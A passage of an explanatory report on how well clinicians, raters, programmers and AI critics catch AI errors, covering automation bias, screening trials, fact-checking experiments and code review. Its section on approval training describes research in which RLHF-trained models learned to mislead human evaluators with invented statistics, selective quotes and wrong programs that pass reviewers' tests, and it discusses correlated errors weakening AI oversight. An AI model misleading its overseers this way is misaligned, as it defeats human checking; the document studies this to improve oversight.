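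The proposed test would reject a model if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than, say, 1.2 times as often as independent errors would predict. In the proposal's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the model is wrong on 60, only the clinician on 80, and both on 15. Joint errors are then 2.1 times as frequent as independence would predict, so the model fails the test. Yet clinicians judging alone are right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%. Many hospitals would reasonably accept that rate if clinicians kept those judgments after seeing the model's answer. A limit on the number of serious errors that both make would be more useful than a limit on the ratio, which almost any pair of judges will exceed.

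Language models can also lose their independence by copying the clinician, which a face recognition model cannot do. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). The model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a model should therefore not show it the clinician's diagnoses.

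### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Two newer experiments also compared readers with different amounts of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) on brain scans. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports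 of 15 invented breast cases, with either a correct or an incorrect AI estimate of the cancer risk. The table shows how often readers called the brain scans unremarkable and how often trainees correctly recommended what to do next in the written cases.

| Task and readers | Compared with | Correct in comparison | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced | AI right | 79.7% | 19.8% |
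| Mammograms, moderately experienced | AI right | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | AI right | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans, inexperienced | No AI | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Brain scans, moderately experienced | No AI | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Brain scans, very experienced | No AI | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Written breast cases, early trainees | AI right | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Written breast cases, advanced trainees | AI right | 90.7% | 89.3% |

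More experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better in all three experiments, but even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. Professional training alone therefore does not reliably protect against automation bias.

Only the brain scan study compares wrong AI advice with no advice. The other two compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the gaps they report include any help readers got from correct advice. But the brain scan figures are imprecise, because each is based on 30 readings.

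The advanced trainees may have done so well because their task was easier than reading an image. They read written descriptions of the scan, so the AI could not affect what they noticed in it. The wrong risk estimates also differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced trainees' median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for correct estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the early trainees' fell only from 4 to 3. When the AI gave a low risk estimate for a cancer, the early trainees chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its estimate was correct.

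The mammogram figures probably overstate the danger in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and wrong on 12 of 40 images. A wrong BI-RADS rating also does not always change the patient's care, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians trained to use AI still made less accurate diagnoses when its suggestions were wrong. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious errors planted in them. According to Amoei and colleagues, wrong recommendations lowered the physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points. The trial had no untrained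 group, so it does not show whether the course helped.

### Second readers who check real errors

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested radiologists on real errors made by a commercial AI and by other radiologists. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women, including 85 with cancer. Each time they saw the marks of a first reader, either the AI or one of five colleagues. The table combines both kinds of first reader and counts each breast separately.

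| First reader's result | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 20 of 52 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 193 of 394 (49%) |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 13 of 316 (4%) |
| Correctly cleared a healthy breast | 55 of 998 (6%) |

The second readers found 20 missed cancers but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found, so the share detected rose only from 85.9% to 87.8%. They helped more with false alarms, which fell from 394 to 256. Sossavi and colleagues count 13 correct AI marks that second readers dismissed, which would account for all 13 of the dismissed cancers.

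The second readers' wrong overrides would matter more if first readers rarely raised false alarms. If a first reader wrongly recalled 15 of 1,000 healthy women for more tests, then at these rates the second reader would cancel about seven of those recalls and wrongly add about 54. Radiologists would presumably recall fewer women in ordinary screening, where cancer is far rarer than in this test, but a hospital cannot assume that they would recall few enough to avoid this problem.

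After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI rather than a human. Sossavi and colleagues, whose team included the AI's maker, take this as a sign that radiologists examine AI opinions more critically. The AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

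Knowing whether the first reader was the AI or a colleague also helped the second readers. They corrected an error in 19.1% of examinations when they knew and in 13.6% when they did not. Hospitals could test the effect of disclosing this at little cost.

### Doctors who give good advice too little weight

In an experiment with 227 radiologists, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, an AI separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists did. But seeing the AI's answers did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave those answers too little weight.

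*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a second mistake by the radiologists in the same research, who treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own information. Someone who does this will become too confident whenever the AI agrees with them, including when both are wrong.

Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also resisted both right and wrong suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The researchers found pure automation bias about 7% of the time and did not consider it the main problem.

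A lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), reported even less harm. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. The 0.6% is a share of all observations, so it does not measure how often pathologists abandoned a correct judgment when the AI was wrong.

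Doctors could protect their own judgments by recording them before they see the AI's answer, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. But a review of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's answer together. The recommendation and the finding may be compatible, since delaying the answer in face matching made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

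### A better screening programme and an unknown catch rate

The Swedish MASAI trial measured how using AI across a whole screening programme affects patients. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

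*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in January 2026, reports the final results. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
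| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial was designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher in the AI programme than in the standard one, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is strong evidence that the AI programme was at least about as safe, but the reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance.

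The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% should also be interpreted carefully. Random assignment should have produced groups with similar numbers of cancers, but by the end of follow-up doctors had found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. The percentages imply that screening found about 338 and 262 of these, respectively. Chance could explain part of the difference in totals. Some of the extra cancers may also have grown so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms until much later, if ever.

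None of these results gives the radiologists' catch rate. An AI that found 80.5% of cancers and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer would produce the same accuracy if the radiologists accepted all its answers, including the wrong ones. The programme would still be better than the standard one, because the AI would find cancers that radiologists used to miss.

In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who saw an AI's advice corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. To measure how well radiologists oversee the AI in a screening trial, researchers would instead need to count the cancers the AI failed to flag and how many of those the radiologists recalled anyway. They would also need the AI's results without a radiologist.

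### Combinations against the better of the two alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes this stricter comparison across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. It reports average effects rather than how often the combination won. The effects are measured in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

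| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI help usually improved people's work, but on average people with AI help did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results varied greatly between experiments. In one set, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI 73%, and with the AI's help people reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but with the AI's help people reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

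Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that telling people the correct answers as they go along might help them work with AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. Compared with the better of the human or the AI alone, the average effect of combining them was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment tested the same task with and without feedback. In face matching, feedback made people miss more impostors when impostors were rare, so hospitals should test separately how it affects missed diseases.

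Evidence on doctors who use language models is still limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies but could pool only two to estimate diagnostic accuracy. The estimate was too uncertain to show that doctors did better with a model than alone. In studies that also tested the AI alone, doctors using it did not always outperform it.

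In a JAMA article reported by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that where AI is consistently better than people, having people correct it is likely to make results worse. The meta-analysis supports this for systems in which people make the final decision, as they did in over 95% of those studied. It does not rule out fusion, in which a formula combines separate answers from people and models. Zöller and colleagues found that adding a physician's answer this way improved the result even when the physician was less accurate than the model. It is uncertain whether this still works with today's stronger models, because the accuracy gap between them and physicians is wider.

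### Further tests and late answers

Doctors have an advantage over face reviewers because they can collect new evidence. A radiologist who doubts an AI's mark can order another scan or a biopsy, much as police could have checked Angela Lipps's bank records before arresting her. But doctors usually order more tests only when someone suspects a problem. If the AI and the radiologist both miss a cancer on a mammogram, the woman usually gets no further tests, just as an impostor gets no further check once a passport gate opens.

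It can also take years to learn whether a reading was correct. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its interval cancer results more than three years later. By then, a hospital might well be using a different version of the AI. Also, not every interval cancer is a reading error. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at 119 such cases, and 82 showed no visible sign of cancer on the original mammogram.

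Late diagnoses can make a human check look better than it is. Suppose an AI misses 20 cancers and radiologists catch 12 of them, a catch rate of 60%. The other eight stay undiagnosed until symptoms appear. If only four of those have been diagnosed when the hospital does its audit, the catch rate will appear to be 12 out of 16, or 75%.

Hospitals can avoid waiting years by testing each new model on old images from patients whose outcomes they now know, including those who developed interval cancers. They can then test radiologists on the model's errors in the same way as face reviewers. Sossavi and colleagues used such images, with two years of follow-up for the women without cancer.

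## Running the same test on language-model answers and code

A tester can hide a face recognition model's verdict and ask the reviewer to judge the same photographs independently. A language model's output is harder to hide. If the model has answered a question, the reviewer can answer it before seeing the model's answer, then compare the two. But a reviewer can't judge a program, an argument or a summary without reading it, and anything misleading in it can affect the judgment.

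Reviewers may catch fewer errors in language-model answers and code than in face recognition if they can't work out the answer themselves or if the output gives persuasive reasons for a wrong one. They may also catch fewer if the developer trained the model on people's approval, which could teach it to make errors that people overlook. But they may catch more if checking an output is easier than producing it.

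### Whether people know the answers that models get wrong

People and language models find different subjects hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested people and 18 models on questions written to make models fail. People were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). Models were most accurate on mathematics (98%) and least accurate on images (83%). People and models answered different selections of the questions, so only the order of the subjects by accuracy can be compared.

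If reviewers at work show the same pattern, they will be more useful for checking counts of objects in a picture, which were easy for people and comparatively hard for models, than for checking logical deduction. People had the most trouble with deduction and models almost always got it right, so a reviewer who disagreed with a model there would usually be wrong.

Other tests show some overlap between human and model errors. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles with three correct human judgments and 18% of those with three wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol shared fewer of these human errors, solving 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday reasoning problem could lead both people and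 models to the wrong answer. But *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives an example of a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often wrongly answered "torch".

An organisation therefore needs the overlap for the kind of question its reviewers will check, because it could learn little about them from an average for "language models".

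### When the answer comes with reasons

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Google DeepMind measured how an AI's reasons affect the people checking its answers. Raters judged whether sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate, and an AI fact-checker did the same. The fact-checker searched the web, selected quotes, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and defined its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict.

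On 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. When the researchers used the majority vote for the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident, and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a different group of raters. The table compares two of these kinds of help against no help. It counts a rater's wrong verdict as a wrong override if the fact-checker was right.

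| What raters saw | Catch rate | Wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| Search results and quotes | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | about 45% | 14% |

The 45% follows from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict wrongly overrode the fact-checker half as often, but they also accepted many errors that people judging alone would have caught. The quotes helped raters when the fact-checker was right and did not reduce their accuracy when it was wrong.

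The fact-checker made about 111 errors on these 280 sentences. At the rates in the table, a rater who saw everything would correct about 50 of them and wrongly change 24 correct verdicts. A rater who saw only the search results and quotes would correct about 71 and wrongly change 35, for a larger net gain. An organisation that wants people to catch errors should therefore consider showing them the source material without the AI's conclusion.

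With the quotes and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%, which leaves about 167 errors. The fact-checker made about 125 of those errors confidently, so no rater was asked about them. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

In a later round, practised raters judging alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the quotes no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Showing them the verdict, reasoning and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help. Organisations should therefore repeat such tests as their reviewers gain experience.

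The experiment also tested two common suggestions for improving oversight. Raters who could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for accurate work did no better than others. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple version of the debate proposal, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy either. The researchers note that their AI was not trained to argue both sides and that raters may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

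A model's conclusion may be part of what persuades people. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people flawed chains of reasoning and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer. Missing steps were the hardest flaws to detect. If the same is true of summaries, a reviewer is more likely to notice a false statement than a missing one, because they can find an omission only by checking the original document.

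Confident wording also affects how much people rely on a model's answers. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on answers with confident phrases about 65% of the time. Warning people about a model's weak points may help, but in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues found that it improved people's ability to predict where the model would fail but not the accuracy of people and model together.

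### Whether code is easier to check than to write

Unlike a face reviewer, a code reviewer can run the program, try unusual inputs and compare the results with what the customer asked for. If evaluating work is easier than producing it, as some alignment proposals assume, code should be a favourable case.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on a small part of code review, judging whether assertions written by a language model were correct. An assertion is a line of code stating something that should be true when the program reaches it, such as that an account balance is not negative. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in their judgments of both kinds.

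That gives a catch rate of 49% and a wrong override rate of 26%. The resulting sensitivity is about 0.6, compared with about 2.6 for the passport officers in the first Sydney test. A team that discarded every assertion such programmers rejected would make more right decisions than a team that kept every assertion, but only if more than 35% of the assertions were wrong.

A reviewer can't judge even a one-line assertion without knowing what the surrounding code does and what it should do. Figuring that out may be most of the work of writing the assertion. Running a program helps only if the reviewer knows which inputs to try and what the output should be.

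### How training on approval favours errors that people miss

Developers train face recognition models on photographs labelled with names. Training counts a match between two different people as an error, however alike they look. The model may still fail on pairs that people also find hard, but training does not reward it for fooling people.

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the same method used to train the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object. RLHF rewards the language model according to a second model that predicts people's ratings (a reward model), so a wrong answer that raters approve of counts as a success.

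A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly. In 16% of its answers it makes plain errors, which raters approve 10% of the time, and in 4% it makes hidden errors, which they approve 80% of the time. They approve 90% of correct answers. After each round, the developer trains the model to give each kind of answer as often as it appears among the approved ones:

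new share = old share × approval rate / share of all answers approved

In the first round, the approved answers, as fractions of all answers, are 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 correct answers, 0.16 × 0.10 = 0.016 plain errors and 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032 hidden errors. Dividing each fraction by their total, 0.768, gives the shares for the next version of the model.

| Rounds of training | Correct | Plain errors | Hidden errors | Catch rate | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all answers |
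|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 76% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 43% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 96.0% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 24% | 3.1% |

The raters are as skilled as before, but their catch rate falls from 76% to 24% because training has removed most of the errors they could see. The model has still improved, and fewer wrong answers get past the raters in total. A falling catch rate alone therefore does not show that approval training has done harm, but an organisation cannot rely on a catch rate it measured before the training.

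Training does harm when raters prefer the hidden errors to correct answers, perhaps because the correct answer is complicated or unwelcome. If they approve 90% of hidden errors and 70% of correct answers, the share of hidden errors would rise every round, from the same 4% of answers at the start to about 38% after ten rounds. The model would seem to the raters to be improving, since the share of its answers they approve would rise from about 61% to almost 80%.

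### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

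For the questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about similar questions and the other on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, the team rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
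|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the models were hardly more often correct. Wen and colleagues calculated the catch rates using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the fall cannot be due to training removing the easy errors, as in the first example above. The new wrong answers to the same questions were more convincing.

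The trained models invented statistics, selected supporting quotes and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests reviewers wrote. When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the code that the model received only the beginning of each passage during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding plausible but could not check it.

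Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model that could read whole passages and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer became less accurate as it gained reward. They did not repeat the human study, the version with task-specific ratings or the training on programs. They did find that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short.

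This largely undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect in the question-answering task. The human judgments are still evidence that a model can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing when the reward does not depend on correctness. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. The strength of that incentive in practice probably depends on how well raters can check the answers. A developer could test this by measuring catch rates before and after training, with raters who have everything they need to judge correctly.

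### Relying on an AI critic

A second AI can review the output before a person does, or in place of a person. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which AI critics caught more bugs in code than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that two then-current models were right only 64% to 69% of the time when judging whether AI-written code worked.

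Newer models do better, but some still introduce errors into correct work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer either returned it unchanged or wrote a new version. The reviewer could not run the program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Correct before → after |
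|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | 91.4% → 82.8% |

As with face matching, adding a weaker reviewer to a stronger first judge made the results worse. No combination did better than Claude alone. The fix rates may overstate how well a reviewer spots errors, because the reviewer could fix a program by solving the problem from scratch.

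In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested reviewers on errors that ordinary tests had missed. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes to Django, a widely used web framework, at three levels of effort. All 90 changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 of them as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The best setting accepted 45% of the wrong changes. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 205 of 495 wrong changes (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%).

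Shen and colleagues report that the stricter tests reject 16.7% of AI-written Django changes that pass the ordinary ones. With that share of errors and the average rates above, rejecting everything the AI reviewer rejects would prevent about as many wrong decisions as it caused. This could still be worthwhile, because a false alarm may require only another look. A person who sees that the AI reviewer has approved a change still has reason to check it, because the chance that it is wrong falls only from about 17% to about 11%.

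Of the 55 changes counted as wrong, 32 are debatable because the original request may not have required what the failed test checked. A human reviewer would face the same uncertainty about what counts as correct.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A critic model from another company may not offer an independent check, because language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the set covering 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the set covering 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

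Suppose a critic answers each question itself and approves the first model's answer if the two agree. The first model makes 100 errors, and the critic is also wrong on 50 of those questions. If their wrong answers matched one time in three, as expected by chance, the critic would approve about 17 of the errors. If they matched 60% of the time, it would approve 30.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but by only 2 to 7 percentage points once Kim and colleagues allowed for other factors. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a critic from a different company may therefore reduce the overlap less than a buyer would expect.

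Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap with an index they call CAPA. CAPA uses the same formula as error consistency (kappa) but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each chooses according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models that match the original two in accuracy and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

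Two models might each be right on 80% of four-option questions and always put all their probability on one option. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.04/3), so expected agreement is 65.3%. If they are instead both wrong on 10% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they are both right on 70% and share a wrong answer on 6%. Observed agreement is then 76%, and CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

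Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Similar models were often also more accurate, which explained part of this correlation, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, but the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

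Among 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as accuracy rose. If that continues, critics will tend to miss more of the errors made by the models they check. But some of the similarity could come from mistakes in the answer keys. Two accurate models that give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong will appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve. Both studies also tested models from early 2025 or earlier on multiple-choice questions, not on programs or long answers.

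A person can add an independent check only if they do more than read the critic's verdict. If the model and the critic make the same mistake, the person sees two systems agree and has more reason to accept the mistake. An organisation that uses a critic should measure how many of its deployed model's real errors get past both the critic and the person.

### Tests and formal proofs

Some outputs can be checked without relying on whether anyone finds them convincing. Code, for example, can be tested by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one, though this shows nothing about other inputs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined AI-written versions of 212 changes to open-source projects and found that passing a project's tests did not guarantee correct code.

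If a developer trains a model to pass tests, the tests take the place of the human raters in the earlier example, and the remaining errors are the ones the tests miss. The final check should therefore include tests that the developer did not use in training and that the model could not see while writing the code.

A formal proof covers every case allowed by its assumptions. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics and software verification, a small core program checks each step of a proof, and persuasive writing cannot make an invalid step pass. A reviewer does not need to follow the proof, but still has to judge whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove and whether its definitions and assumptions are right.

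Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and several people can do it independently. But assertions are also short formal statements, and programmers in the assertion experiment caught only 49% of the incorrect ones. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) points out that formal checking of AI-written code relies on properties written by experts or by language models. It proposes that users first confirm a plain-language description of what the program does.

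Requirements that nobody has written down are a problem for every kind of reviewer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes five programs that broke conventions of their field, for example by assuming a 365-day year when calculating part of an insurance premium. AI reviewers caught these errors between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. With only five programs, this range is weak evidence of typical rates. Still, a reviewer who does not know the convention has no reason to object, and a formal proof would not help if the statement being proved left the convention out.

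The table compares different outputs on the three conditions for a useful human check. "Measured" marks experimental results, and "inferred" marks conclusions that no experiment described here has tested.

| Output | Right where the model is wrong | Keep to it when they see the output | Leave correct outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of an unsure AI fact-checker | Measured: 61.5% | Measured: about 45% with reasoning and verdict shown | Measured: 14% wrongly overridden with reasoning and verdict shown |
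| Answers about a long passage, three-minute limit | Not measured separately | Measured: 53% to 59% caught before RLHF, 30% to 35% after (cause disputed) | Inferred: many wrong overrides, given the time limit |
| Short programs, ten-minute limit | Not measured separately | Measured: 70% caught before training on easy tests, 52% after | Inferred: fewer wrong overrides if reviewers must show a failing test |
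| AI-written assertions | Not measured separately | Measured: 49% caught | Measured: 26% wrongly overridden |
| Summaries | Inferred: only if reviewers read the original | Inferred: omissions harder to catch than false statements | Inferred: few wrong overrides if reviewers must cite the original |
| Proofs accepted by Lean | Inferred: needed only for the statement and assumptions | Inferred: persuasion can affect only the judgment of the statement | Inferred: no reason to override the proof itself |
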